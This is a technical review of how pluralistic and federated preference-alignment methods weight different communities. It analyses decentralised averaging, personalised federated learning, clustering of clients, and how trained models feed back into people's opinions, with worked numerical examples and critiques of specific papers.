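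A more serious limitation is that PluralLLM supplies both the rewards and the final scores. The experiments show that a language model can learn to match PluralLLM's predictions, even on new questions, but not that the people in each group would agree with the answers. Many countries answered only some of the questions, and PluralLLM predicts the rest. If its predictions for a country with little data are wrong, training moves the model towards the mistake and the score goes up.

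The tasks are also much narrower than most uses of a language model. All the questions are multiple choice, and the model describes the opinions of a typical group without advising anyone or taking a side. A single set of percentages can be moderately close to many countries' answers, whereas advice may have to favour one view. The 2025 paper acknowledges that the survey may be relatively easy to reconcile across groups.

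Adaptive weights would give real communities another reason to misreport. In the example with past scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the best-served community gets 9% of the weight. If it had reported 0.3 less for every response, its past score would be 0.6 and it would get 67%. It could do this without changing how it ranked the responses. The experiments couldn't reveal this problem because every client used the same fixed predictor and had nothing to gain from misreporting.

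### Raters, scales and disagreement

Developers influence whose preferences count even before they combine any rewards, when they choose the raters, the rating scale and how to handle disagreement. Ali, Zhao and colleagues measured these effects in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (AAAI-26). They recruited 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany. Each rated five responses to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities, which gave 27,375 ratings.

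Raters disagreed in about 85% of cases. Men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. Agreement within each group was also weak, at 0.33 to 0.44 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. Treating women or conservatives as one community therefore hides a good deal of disagreement among its members.

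The researchers then fine-tuned seven language models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on different versions of the ratings. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' answers, and the researchers combined the results across models:

| Change in the training data | Effect |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | Toxicity 0.035 lower |
| Liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' | Emotional awareness 0.049 higher |
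| White participants' ratings instead of Black participants' | Emotional awareness 0.046 higher |
| Five-point scale instead of two-point | Toxicity 0.044 lower |
| All ratings instead of a majority vote | Toxicity 0.084 lower |
| All ratings instead of only unanimous ones | Toxicity 0.203 lower |

Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242 compared with an untuned model, while a majority vote reduced it by 0.158. The paper's claim that preserving disagreement works 53% better comes from these figures. How disagreement was handled affected toxicity more than twice as much as replacing men's ratings with women's did.

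Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information about safety, but their other results complicate this. Averaging each response's ratings and rounding to the nearest point on the scale reduced toxicity by 0.229, almost as much as keeping every rating separate. Like a majority vote, averaging hides disagreement from the model, but it uses every rating, so the result depends less on one person's judgement. Using only the first rater's score reduced toxicity by 0.146.

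The amount of data may also have affected the results, since the paper doesn't mention making the datasets equal in size. Only about 15% of the responses had unanimous ratings, so the models trained on those had far fewer examples. The two-point scale also left out every neutral rating.

The comparisons between groups rely on GPT-4o-mini to judge the models. Conservative and Black participants tended to see more emotional awareness in the responses, and GPT-4o-mini rated the models trained on their ratings as showing less of it. Those participants might have scored the same answers higher than GPT-4o-mini did. Human experts agreed with GPT-4o-mini 85% of the time, but the study didn't ask members of each group to judge the models trained on their own ratings. The study therefore shows that the choice of raters changes a model's behaviour, but not whether each group got a model it would prefer.

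## Training between peers without a server

In peer-to-peer training, how much each community counts depends on the attention its neighbours give its model, because nobody sets the weights pᵢ. *Decentralized Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) traces such methods back to at least the 1980s and explains that they are commonly called gossip algorithms because information travels along the links of a network much as gossip does.

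### What the network minimises

In decentralised gradient descent, each community takes a small step that reduces its own loss fᵢ, and then averages the result with its neighbours' results. With learning rate η, a round is

xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (xⱼ(t) − η∇fⱼ(xⱼ(t)))

where ∇fⱼ is the gradient, the direction in which community j's loss rises fastest. Averaging leaves the influence-weighted average of the copies unchanged, so only the local steps move it. In one round it changes by

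−η Σ sᵢ∇fᵢ(xᵢ)

If the copies are close together, this is an ordinary gradient step on the loss Σ sᵢfᵢ(x). The network therefore minimises the sum of the communities' losses, each weighted by that community's influence sᵢ, even if the communities intended to count equally.

Suppose the three communities have the loss ½(x − eᵢ)², with a target eᵢ of 1 for the centre and 0 for the outer two. Equal weights would put the minimum at ⅓, but influences of ¼, ⅜ and ⅜ put it at ¼. These are the positions after averaging, once training has settled:

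| Learning rate | Centre | Each outer community | Influence-weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.252 | 0.249 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.268 | 0.244 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.25 |

At a learning rate of 1, each community's model returns fully to its own target before every round of averaging, so the copies never get close to one another. The weighted average stays at exactly ¼ because the three losses have the same shape. With other losses, large steps can shift it. The starting models don't affect any of these results, whereas in repeated averaging without training they determine the outcome. When communities take different numbers of local steps, those numbers multiply their influence, just as they multiply the nominal weights under a server.

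How small the steps must be depends on the network. Palmieri, Valerio and colleagues (2026), in *How Network Topology and Data Heterogeneity Shape Decentralized Learning*, study networks in which links have the same strength in both directions. They prove that the disagreement left after averaging settles at no more than

ηGρ / (1 − ρ)

where G limits how much the communities' gradients differ and ρ is the size of λ₂, the factor by which the slowest pattern of disagreement shrinks each round. In the three-community network ρ is 0.8, so the limit is 4ηG. For two blocs that keep 99% of their attention inside, ρ is 0.98 and the limit is 49ηG. The blocs would need steps about twelve times smaller to get the same guarantee.

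### Restoring equal influence

The simplest repair is to choose attention weights whose columns also sum to one. Liu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Row-Stochastic Matrices Can Provably Outperform Doubly Stochastic Matrices in Decentralized Learning*, give a rule that can produce equal influence or any other chosen division. A community i with dᵢ neighbours gives neighbour j the weight

((1 − ε) / dᵢ) × min(1, λⱼdᵢ / (λᵢdⱼ))

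and keeps the rest. The λ's are the intended influences, and ε is a small share that everyone keeps to prevent endless cycling. With ε at 0.2, equal influence requires the centre to keep 0.2 and give each outer community 0.4, while each outer community gives the centre 0.4. If influence should instead follow membership, with 200 people in the centre and 400 in each outer community, the outer communities give the centre only 0.2.

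To use this rule, neighbours must tell each other how many links they have and what influence they are meant to have. The links must also run both ways, and everyone must follow the rule. If the centre kept a weight of 0.4 for itself under the equal-influence weights, its influence would rise from ⅓ to 0.4, and its neighbours might never find out.

Communities could also keep their influence in the averaging equal and multiply each community's loss by its intended weight. Liu and colleagues note that both approaches minimise the same weighted sum of losses, but prove that building the weights into the averaging can be faster. They advise giving more links to participants that are meant to count for more.

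When links run only one way, a community may know how many others it receives from or how many it sends to, but not both. Push-sum works if each community knows how many others receive its model. Each community divides the value of each parameter into portions, keeps one and sends out the rest, and does the same with a counter that starts at 1. It then adds the portions it receives to the one it kept and divides each parameter total by the counter total.

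Suppose the centre starts at 1 and the outer communities at 0. The centre splits what it holds into thirds, and each outer community splits what it holds in half. After one round, the centre's estimate is 0.25 and each outer community's is 0.40. After three rounds, all three estimates are within 0.003 of ⅓. The method works because no portion is lost, so the parameters always total 1 and the counters always total 3. Stochastic Gradient Push, which Palmieri and colleagues mention, adds training steps to this procedure. The procedure would not suit a community that publishes its model for anyone to download, because it cannot count its observers.

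A community that knows only which others it observes can instead correct its own training steps. In *Achieving Linear Speedup and Near-Optimal Complexity for Decentralized Optimization over Row-stochastic Networks*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2025) analyse Pull-Diag, which divides each community's gradient by that community's estimated influence, so a community with twice the influence takes steps half as large.

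To estimate its influence, each community keeps a list with one entry per community, starting with 1 for itself and 0 for the others. The communities average their lists with the same attention weights they use for their models, and each community's own entry converges to its influence. The centre's entry falls from 1 to 0.4, 0.28 and 0.256 in three rounds, close to its limit of 0.25. An outer community's entry converges more slowly and is still 0.43 after ten rounds, when its limit is 0.375. The communities must be able to tell one another apart, and the lists grow with the network.

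### Hubs and the periphery

Most experiments on network position use classification data, such as labelled images. Typically, one participant has examples that the others lack, and researchers measure how well the others' models learn from those examples.

Palmieri and colleagues linked this to influence. In their networks, each participant averages its own model and its neighbours' equally, so its influence is proportional to its number of links plus one. They then split each participant's gradient by class of image. If a class makes up a share pᵢ of participant i's data, its gradient enters the network's shared update with weight

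sᵢpᵢ

The amount of data doesn't appear in this formula. A participant with 20 images and one with 20,000 carry the same weight if they have the same influence and the same mix of classes. If only participant i has a certain class, the pull of that class relative to everything else is roughly

sᵢpᵢ / (1 − sᵢpᵢ)

provided that the gradients are of similar size and the other participants' gradients point in about the same direction.

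In the test, every participant had ten images of a handwritten 0, and one participant also had ten images of a 1. When 30 participants are all linked to each other, the formula puts the pull of the 1s at 1 to 59. With 100 participants it is 1 to 199, about 3.4 times weaker. The larger network did learn the 1s more slowly, and the two networks' accuracy curves matched closely when the researchers stretched the smaller network's time axis by a factor of 3.4. They call this comparison exploratory because the formula describes the size of the pull, not how long learning takes.

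They also placed the 1s at different points in a network of 30 participants with only 56 links and a few hubs:

| Participant with the 1s | Links | Influence | Pull of the 1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 18 | 0.134 | 1 to 14 |
| Peripheral participant | 2 | 0.021 | 1 to 94 |
| Any participant, with all possible links | 29 | 0.033 | 1 to 59 |

The network with a hub learned to recognize 1s faster than the fully linked network when the hub held the images of 1s, but more slowly when a peripheral participant held them. Both cases used the same network, so mixing speed cannot explain the difference between them. However, each case was run only once, on one network. When all participants had images of all ten digits, five networks with different shapes learned at almost the same speed.

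The group had already found this pattern in experiments. Palmieri, Boldrini and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of network topology on the performance of Decentralized Federated Learning*, describe a dilution effect, in which a hub averages so many models that one good model from the periphery hardly changes the result. Hubs also pull other participants' models towards what the hubs have learned. *The effect of network topologies on fully decentralized learning* (2023) adds that knowledge rarely spreads beyond tightly knit groups.

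Both studies also found that knowledge from poorly connected participants spreads better when the network has fewer links. The influence formula may explain this. If the network in the table had 112 links instead of 56, the influence of a participant with two links would fall from 0.021 to 0.012.

In *Topology-Aware Knowledge Propagation in Decentralized Learning*, Sakarvadia, Hudson and colleagues (2025) tried to help rare knowledge spread by changing the attention weights. They used four image datasets and one of number sequences, in networks of 8 to 64 participants, one of which had unusual data. In the image tests, a tenth of that participant's pictures had a red square in the corner, and these all carried the same label, whatever they showed. They tested every participant's model on such pictures over 40 rounds. With the usual ways of averaging, these pictures were harder to learn than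 ordinary ones, especially in networks divided into tight clusters.

The "topology-aware" methods give more weight to neighbours that have many links or that lie on many of the shortest paths between other nodes. They raised accuracy on the unusual data by an average of 123% over the baselines, without reducing accuracy on ordinary data. The baselines were equal weights, weights based on amount of data, random weights, and an equal average of all the models in the network, as a server might compute.

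The gain is weak evidence about the periphery, because the unusual data always sat with one of the four best-connected participants. Even among these four, the data spread less well from the less connected ones. The new weights also count hubs more heavily, and a hub counts itself more heavily. Both changes increase the hub's influence, so a community with few links would probably find it harder to affect the others. Sakarvadia and colleagues warn that their methods also spread malicious data, and the red squares were themselves a standard way of planting hidden behaviour in a model.

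### When communities want different things

In these image experiments, a model that recognises both 0s and 1s has a low loss for every participant, so participants' influence affects only how soon training reaches it. When preferences conflict, no model has a low loss for everyone, and influence determines which model training produces.

Suppose the 30 participants in the network with hubs are communities choosing between responses X and Y. One community prefers X in 90% of comparisons, and the other 29 prefer it in 46%. With small steps, the shared model's predicted chance that X beats Y is a weighted average of these rates, as it was with a server, but the weights are now the communities' influence. The prediction is 52% if the unusual community is the hub, and 47% if it is the peripheral one or all communities have equal influence. The hub can therefore change which response the model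 favours. Unlike the participant with the 1s, a peripheral community that disagrees with the rest cannot make up for its low influence by waiting.

A peripheral community may still prevail on topics that nobody else has rated, since its preferences meet little direct opposition there, though training may stop before they have spread. The class formula also suggests that a community's weight on a topic depends on what share of its comparisons are about that topic. If a community spreads its comparisons over ten topics, it will have less effect on each than an equally influential community that rates only one.

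These calculations assume that the copies' parameters stay close together. Averaging the parameters of very different copies may not produce a model whose behaviour lies between theirs, but averaging their log-probabilities does.

Two experiments from 2026 tuned language models on preferences without a server. Jiang used five participants, each with its own copy of DistilGPT-2, a small language model, and 120 comparisons. The comparisons came either from votes on Reddit answers or from ratings of an AI assistant's replies. He measured how far apart the models were at the end of training:

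| Network | Disagreement, Reddit data | Disagreement, assistant data |
|---|---|---|
| All possible links | about 0 | 0.04 |
| Ring | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Line | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Hub with four spokes | 0.40 | 1.72 |

Jiang's theory, which assumes equal influence, predicted less disagreement in the hub network than in the ring. He attributes the failure of this prediction to the hub's asymmetric position in such a small network. The attention weights may also have been unbalanced. If the weights were symmetric, the hub could give each of its four spokes at most a quarter of its attention on average, and each spoke would have to give the hub the same share in return. At least 75% of the disagreement between spokes would then remain after each round, but the paper lists 45%. Either that figure is wrong or the weights did not give everyone equal influence. If each participant had simply averaged all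 the models it had access to, including its own, the hub would have had 38% of the influence instead of 20%.

The experiment couldn't show whether the hub's preferences prevailed, because Jiang reported only the loss, the size of the gradient and the disagreement. The participants' comparisons were also separate slices of the same dataset, so there is no reason to expect their preferences to be strongly opposed.

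Jiang, Liu and Sarkar (2026), in *Vision Paper*, made the participants more different by giving three of the five mostly assistant ratings and the other two mostly Reddit votes. The participants formed a ring in which each gave a weight of one half to itself and a quarter to each neighbour, so all had equal influence. Training without a server reduced the loss to about 0.55, compared with 0.42 when all the data was in one place. The model was tiny and the dataset had 120 comparisons, and the paper presents the results as a demonstration.

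In another version, each participant regularly replaced its reference model with an average of nearby models. The loss stayed between 0.68 and 0.70, about the same as for a model that has learned nothing. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the moving references, but the loss is also a poor measure of learning here. Direct preference optimisation measures how far a model has moved from its reference, so replacing the reference with something close to the current model pushes the loss back towards 0.69, whatever the model has already learned.

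The paper also describes two clients with opposite preferences whose updates cancel out, and attributes this to their different references. But the updates would cancel with a shared reference too, because as many comparisons would favour one response as the other. When the two clients have equal weights, the correct result is a model that stays undecided between the responses.

Neither experiment measured how well the final models served each participant. The assistant ratings and Reddit votes also covered different texts, so one model might have satisfied both groups. A direct test would assign communities opposite judgements of the same responses, move one community between the hub and the periphery, and count how often the final models gave the response that community preferred.

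## Giving communities separate models

Communities compete over a model's values because they must all use the same model. Personalised federated learning avoids part of this conflict by having clients train some parameters together, while each client, or each cluster of similar clients, keeps its own version of the rest. A community then has a large effective weight in its own version and little or none in the others. Whose values prevail still depends largely on who gets a version and what all the versions share.

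### Clusters of similar clients

Wu and colleagues call their method of averaging binary selectors FedBis. In the same paper, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, they propose FedBiscuit, which trains several selectors for clusters of clients with similar preferences.

Each selector first trains for 50 rounds with randomly chosen clients, so the selectors come out slightly different. The server then sends all the selectors to every client at regular intervals. Each client tests them on comparisons it has set aside and reports the losses. The server assigns each client to the selector with the lowest loss, then moves clients out of the largest clusters until cluster sizes differ by at most one. Each cluster trains its own selector until the next regrouping.

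The clusters share one language model. Their selectors vote on which of two responses is better, and the server trains the model on the majority's choices. A community with its own cluster can therefore lose every vote. As in an election by district, a minority can also decide the result. If there are three clusters of equal size and each selector follows the majority in its cluster, a little over half the clients in two clusters is enough, which is just over a third of all clients.

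Wu and colleagues tested both methods on summaries of Reddit posts, using comparisons from 53 annotators. Another model judged the final summaries against human-written ones. Google's Gemma-2B won 67% of these contests before training, and 49% after clients had trained it directly on their comparisons. With selectors, it won more often:

| Model used as selector | FedBis | FedBiscuit, 3 clusters | FedBiscuit, 5 clusters |
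|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2-0.5B | **87%** | 78% | 74% |
| Gemma-2B | 77% | **84%** | 83% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | **83%** | 82% | 79% |

Wu and colleagues say FedBis generally did better because the annotators met from time to time to reach a consensus, which left few differences for clusters to capture. That doesn't explain why FedBiscuit did better with Gemma-2B as the selector.

A second test, on answering questions, simulated 200 clients by giving each a different mix of 18 Reddit topics. The preferred answer was the one with more likes from Reddit users. LLaMA-2-7B's answers beat GPT-4's in 4.8% of comparisons before training, and in at best 5.3% with FedBis and 5.6% with FedBiscuit. The last two figures are within each other's margin of error, and with Gemma-2B the best result came from FedBis. The clients differed more in what they asked about than in what they valued, and neither test measured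 how well the final model served each client.

### A shared adapter with personal heads

*FedPDPO* (Zhu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) gives each client its own model. All clients start from the same frozen language model and add a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra parameters that changes how the model processes text. The server averages the adapters, weighting each by the size of that client's dataset.

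Three personal parts stay with each client. A "bottleneck" adapter blends the outputs of the frozen model and the shared adapter. A language head turns the result into probabilities for the next word, and a reward head turns it into a reward for the whole response. In each round, a client first trains its personal parts with the shared adapter fixed, then trains the shared adapter with the personal parts fixed.

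To the reward gap that DPO infers from the model's probabilities, FedPDPO adds the gap from the reward head:

combined gap = DPO gap + w × s × reward-head gap

where s brings the two gaps to a similar size and w rises from 0.5 to 1.5 during training. With DistilGPT-2, a client trains about 39 million parameters and shares only 0.3 million of them. There is no matching step, because each client uses the model it trained. A newcomer would have to train its own heads.

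The table shows how often the models gave the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one, averaged over clients and five runs:

| How the clients differed | Federated averaging with DPO | Best other method | FedPDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of film-review comparisons (10 clients) | 76.5% | 80.4% | **85.2%** |
| Programming language (11 clients) | 84.1% | 88.3% | **92.8%** |
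| Dataset (3 clients) | 68.3% | 70.6% | **73.4%** |

In the film-review test, accuracy fell to 81.9% without the reward head and to 82.4% without the bottleneck adapter, so both contributed.

However, every client in the film-review test preferred positive reviews, and every client in the programming test preferred secure code. The results therefore show that personal parts help clients with different kinds of data, but not that they settle conflicts over values. Zhu and colleagues didn't test clients that trained entirely alone, so the benefit of sharing the adapter is unknown.

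Jiang and Sarkar (2026), in *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters*, reverse the division by having clients share the whole base model and keep their adapters private. In a test with five clients and 120 comparisons each, accuracy rose from 30–60% to 75–85%, about the same as with a single shared model. They measured accuracy on the comparisons the clients had trained on.

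### Inferring a client's type

*Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes FedVPA-GP, a method that trains one language model to behave differently for different users. An encoder represents a client's preferences as a vector of 32 numbers, which it infers from the differences between the responses the client chose and those it rejected. The selector uses this vector when it compares responses.

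With little data per client, such vectors tend to become indistinguishable. FedVPA-GP counters this in two ways. First, each client receives summaries of other clients' vectors, and training pulls its own vector towards a weighted mixture of them. The client learns the weights during training and tends to favour clients similar to itself. Second, the server sorts the clients' average vectors into clusters of equal size, and training pulls each cluster towards a different point. Clients keep their comparisons private, but the summaries could reveal what type of preferences they have.

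The server then uses the selector and the clients' vectors to label pairs of responses to its own prompts, and trains the language model on the labeled pairs. For a new user, it infers a vector from some of that user's comparisons, with no further training.

The experiments used Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. Half the clients had only helpfulness comparisons and half had only harmlessness ones. A GPT-4 model judged the trained model's responses against those of the untrained model. These are the win rates for Gemma-2B:

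| Method | Helpful, 10 clients | Harmless, 10 clients | Helpful, 100 clients | Harmless, 100 clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedBiscuit | 52% | 82% | 43% | 76% |
| Vectors without the two additions | 67% | 89% | 53% | 80% |
| FedVPA-GP | **73%** | **96%** | **60%** | **92%** |

The method worked almost as well for clients that had not taken part in training, scoring 63% for helpfulness and 91% for harmlessness, compared with 65% and 94% for clients that had.

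These clients differed more than those in the FedPDPO tests, but the differences were artificially simple. There were exactly two types of client, and the researchers set the number of clusters to two. According to the appendix, each evaluation was limited to 30 responses, so a single win rate has a standard error of up to 9 percentage points.

It is also unclear how the published formula could produce the gains, unless the code differs from it. The formula adds one amount to option A's score and another to option B's, and both amounts depend only on the vector, not on the content of the responses. A fixed vector could therefore make the selector favour whichever response comes first, but not helpful responses over harmless ones. Equal-sized clusters should also have lowered the win rates when eight of ten clients cared about helpfulness, because some of the eight would have had to join the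 other two. Yet with Qwen-2-0.5B the win rates were 68% and 87%, close to the 66% and 89% for an even split.

### Which communities get a cluster

Suppose 100 clients from four communities differ in how cautious they want answers to be, on a scale from 0 to 10. Each cluster's model takes the average position of its members, and the server chooses the clusters that minimise the total squared distance between clients and their models. The table shows the position of the model each community gets:

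| | West: 5 clients at 0 | North: 50 clients at 2 | South: 30 clients at 5 | East: 15 clients at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two clusters | 1.8 | 1.8 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Three clusters | 1.8 | 1.8 | 5 | 9 |
| Three clusters of equal size | 1.7 | 1.7 or 3.1 | 3.1 or 6.8 | 6.8 |

With two clusters, East shares a model with South, which has twice as many clients. A third cluster gives each of them its own model, but West still has to share with North. Putting two communities of sizes m and n together adds

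mn / (m + n) × d²

to the total, where d is the distance between them. Separating South from East therefore saves 160, while separating West from North saves only 18. To get the third cluster, West would have to be about six points away from North instead of two. A small community has to be much more unusual than a large one to get its own model.

FedBiscuit's rule that clusters be equal in size would take away most of East's gain, because 18 clients from South would join its cluster. But the rule also stops small clusters from having too much power when selectors vote. Suppose the vote is between a response at 2 and one at 7, and each selector picks the nearer one. With three unequal clusters, 7 wins because the selectors of South and East pick it, although 55 of the 100 clients are closer to 2. With equal clusters, two of the three selectors pick 2.

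Kim and colleagues found a similar order in their simulation with groups of 15, 15, 5 and 5 clients. Both large groups wanted elementary-level answers and both small ones wanted PhD-level answers, but within each pair one group wanted humour and the other didn't. With two clusters, their method separated clients by level. With three, it also split the large groups by humour. It gave the small groups separate clusters only when there were four.

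They also tested a version of FedBiscuit in which each client kept its cluster's selector and trained it further on its own data. The table gives the clients' average accuracy afterwards:

| Clients | 2 clusters | 3 clusters | 4 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with four opposed groups | 73.5% | 77.0% | 80.8% |
| 34 real annotators | 58.9% | 57.5% | 57.1% |

Using more clusters helped where distinct groups existed, but may have hurt slightly with real annotators. Those annotators came from a single summarisation project whose members met to reach a consensus, so there may have been few distinct groups to find.

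### Small communities and the shared part

Splitting clients up also leaves each model with less data. In Kim and colleagues' simulation with four equal groups, clients that trained alone reached 58% accuracy after roughly one pass through their 1,200 comparisons, while clients that started from a jointly trained model reached about 95% with the same amount of local training.

Before this local training, the joint model's accuracy was 50%, no better than chance. Ten local steps raised it to 93%. Models trained separately for each true group started at 92% and finished at 91%. Kim and colleagues explain that all clients agree on what distinguishes two responses, such as humour, and disagree only about which response is better. Averaging keeps the shared knowledge and leaves the model with almost no preference, so a client can quickly train it to prefer either kind of response.

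This worked less well when the groups were unequal. After 200 rounds of joint training, the model leaned so strongly towards the majority that its average accuracy was only 62% after ten local steps. Giving each group a similar share of the training raised this to 92%. Training for longer helped almost as much, with 400 rounds of ordinary federated averaging and ten local steps reaching 91%. In this simulation, the weighting of the shared part affected how much training small communities needed to get a good model more than it affected how good that model could become.

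With real annotators, the differences were smaller. After local training, accuracy was 64% for Kim and colleagues' method, 63% for ordinary federated averaging and 57% for FedBiscuit. The gap between the first two is too small to show that balancing the groups helped. FedBiscuit was also at a disadvantage in these tests because its averaging rule moves a selector only slightly in each round. In the simulation with 40 equal clients, each returned copy moved its cluster's selector only a fortieth of the way toward that copy. The comparison with models trained on the true groups is therefore more direct evidence against separate starting models.

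Even if every client has its own heads, the question of how to weight clients remains for any part of the model they share. In FedPDPO's test with three datasets, the Python-programming client supplied 27% of the training data and so had 27% of the nominal weight in the shared adapter. Each client made the same number of passes through its own data, which with plain gradient steps would have reduced the programming client's effective weight to 22%.

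### For and against separate models

Jiang and Sarkar argue that some preferences should not be averaged, such as those of an intensive-care clinician and someone looking for a restaurant. But they rarely ask the same questions, so one model could probably serve both. The case for separate models is stronger when people want different answers to the same question. The FedVPA-GP paper argues that a single reward model imposes a consensus that doesn't exist. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment*, by Guan, Wu and colleagues, criticises current training methods as "one-size-fits-all".

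Kim and colleagues' results weaken the case for training a separate model for each group from the start, but not the case for personal models, since every client in their method ends up with its own reward model. Wu and colleagues instead want one language model that reflects the common preferences of many users. They use clusters partly so that a response needs approval from several selectors, which makes the language model less likely to benefit from exploiting one selector's mistakes.

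*Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* also warns that extreme personalisation can create "filter bubbles" and reinforce harmful biases. In its own experiment, harmlessness is just one type of preference, so a user whose comparisons concern only helpfulness gets a model trained to give harmlessness less priority.

Guan and colleagues want models to adapt to individuals "within ethical boundaries", but those boundaries would be the same for everyone. Other decisions also need a common answer. Hospitals that share a waiting list can each have a model that explains the rules in its own way, but they must all use the same rule for who goes first. Communities still need a pooling rule or a vote for such decisions, and a small community can lose even if it has its own model.

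## When the trained model changes the communities it learns from

The methods above take each community's preferences as given, but people may change their views after consulting the models that learn from them. The next model then trains on views the last one helped form, so communities may end up with different weights from the ones its developers chose.

### The model as one more participant

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, add such a model to DeGroot's averaging. If m(t) is the model's position after t rounds and xᵢ(t) is person i's, then

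m(t+1) = ρ m(t) + (1 − ρ) Σ wⱼxⱼ(t)

xᵢ(t+1) = (1 − uᵢ) Σⱼ Aᵢⱼxⱼ(t) + uᵢ m(t)

The training weight wⱼ is person j's share of the training data, so the weights sum to one. At each update the model keeps a share ρ of its old position, so a low ρ means fast updating. Person i gives the model a share uᵢ of their attention. The model's first position is the average of everyone's starting views, weighted by wⱼ.

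In a drawing of the network, the model is one more point, which observes people and which people observe. If everyone gives it the same share u, its influence is

u / (u + 1 − ρ)

This is the same formula as for a hub and its spokes, even though the spokes here also influence one another. Like a hub, a model that changes slowly can have a large influence even if people give it little attention. In effect, that influence belongs to the people whose views the model learned first.

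Acemoglu and colleagues also derive everyone's final weights for any network:

final weights = (w + zA) / (1 + Σzⱼ), where z = (1 − ρ) w (I − (I − U)A)⁻¹

Here w is the list of training weights and U is the diagonal matrix of the shares uᵢ. The first term, w, comes from the model's initial training data. The second, zA, comes from people's own averaging, which the model has affected by then.

### A majority and a minority

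Suppose that a majority is twice as large as a minority, and that links within a group are five times as likely as links between groups. Members of the majority then give 91% of their attention to their own group, and members of the minority give 71% to theirs. Without a model, the majority has 76% of the influence, although it makes up 67% of the population. If everyone then gives a model 20% of their attention, the majority's final weight is:

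| Majority's share of the training weight | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 86% | 89% |
| 67% | 72% | 69% | 67% |
| 50% | 64% | 56% | 51% |

Acemoglu and colleagues judge the result by the "learning gap", the distance between the consensus and the plain average of the starting views. If the majority starts at 1 and the minority at 0, this is the difference between the majority's final weight and 67%. The gap is 9 points without a model. With one at ρ = 0.5, the gap is 16 points if the majority supplies 90% of the training weight, 5 points if it supplies 67%, and 3 points if it supplies half.

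When everyone relies on the model equally, a majority π times as large as the minority always gains from the model if its share of the training weight exceeds π²/(π² + 1), which is 80% here. The more the groups keep to themselves, the larger the gap becomes. Extra weight for the minority is harder to judge. The next table uses a model that gives the majority 40% of the training weight, with ρ = 0.5 and 5% of everyone's attention:

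| Links within a group, compared with links between groups | Majority's weight without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times as likely | 67% | 65% |
| 5 times as likely | 76% | 70% |
| 100 times as likely | 80% | 52% |

The model brings the majority closer to its 67% only in the middle row. There is little to correct when the groups mix freely, and when they hardly listen to each other, the model is almost the only connection between them, so its training weights nearly determine the outcome.

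### How fast the model should update

A developer rarely knows how segregated people are or how much each group uses the model. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu and colleagues therefore ask whether a single training weight can narrow the gap across a wide range of segregation and for every pattern of use. They prove that a range of weights can do so when ρ is above a threshold of ½ or higher, but practically none can when ρ is below that threshold.

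Two extreme cases show why fast updating fails. Suppose the majority gives 99% of its attention to itself, the minority gives 95% to itself, and ρ = ½. If the majority hardly uses the model, its share of the training weight must be below 13% to narrow the gap. If the majority relies on the model for almost everything and the minority hardly uses it, the majority's share must be above 89%. No share meets both conditions. With slower updating, at ρ = 0.99, any share between 58% and 69% works in both cases.

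A slow model stays close to its first position, which it learned before the groups had influenced each other unequally. This makes it almost a frozen participant that passes the same average to everyone. Slow updating removes most of the network's effect but strengthens the effect of the training weights. In the first table, an even split between the groups gives a gap of 3 points at ρ = 0.5 and 16 points at ρ = 0.99. The test is also very demanding, since it includes societies where one group uses the model for nearly everything and the other ignores it.

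### One global model or several local ones

Acemoglu and colleagues then suppose there are two topics and each group has first-hand information about only one of them. The ideal outcome on each topic is for everyone to adopt the informed group's view. A local model learns about its topic only from the informed group, and that group relies on the model more than the other group does.

The next table uses the groups from the first example, with ρ = 0.5. Everyone gives the global model 20% of their attention. The informed group gives its local model 20%, and the other group gives it 10%.

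| | No model | Global model trained equally on both groups | Local models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority's weight on its own topic | 76% | 64% | 86% |
| Minority's weight on its own topic | 24% | 36% | 51% |

Local models always do better than no model, and replacing them with one global model worsens the result on at least one topic. A global model treats every topic alike, so the two figures in its column must add up to 100%. It can raise one only by lowering the other, while two local models can raise both.

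### When the communities disagree about values

These results concern estimates of a fact. When people have different values, the learning gap no longer measures error, but the formula for the final weights still holds. In the two-group example, the gap still measures how far the majority's weight is from its share of the population, which is the fair target if every person counts equally. If each group should count equally instead, the target is 50%, and an even split at ρ = 0.99 almost reaches it.

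The threshold also still holds as a claim about each group's weight. Someone who doesn't know the network can keep that weight near the group's population share only if the model updates slowly. The case for local models is weaker, because it assumes that one group has nothing to contribute on the other's topic. Both groups may have preferences about how a hospital treats its patients, and a local model trained on one group would ignore the other's.

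Acemoglu and colleagues' model also adds no bias of its own. If it had a bias from its training, like the language models that Yazici and colleagues tested, that bias could eventually outweigh everyone's starting views.

### How far models move opinions

The attention people give a model is hard to measure directly, but experiments on persuasion offer some evidence. Models are very persuasive in conversations that researchers set up. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on a combined sample of 19,145 and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that models beat even championship debaters, apparently because they supply more information more quickly. After coaching, the human experts could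 match a model that had to write at human speed and length.

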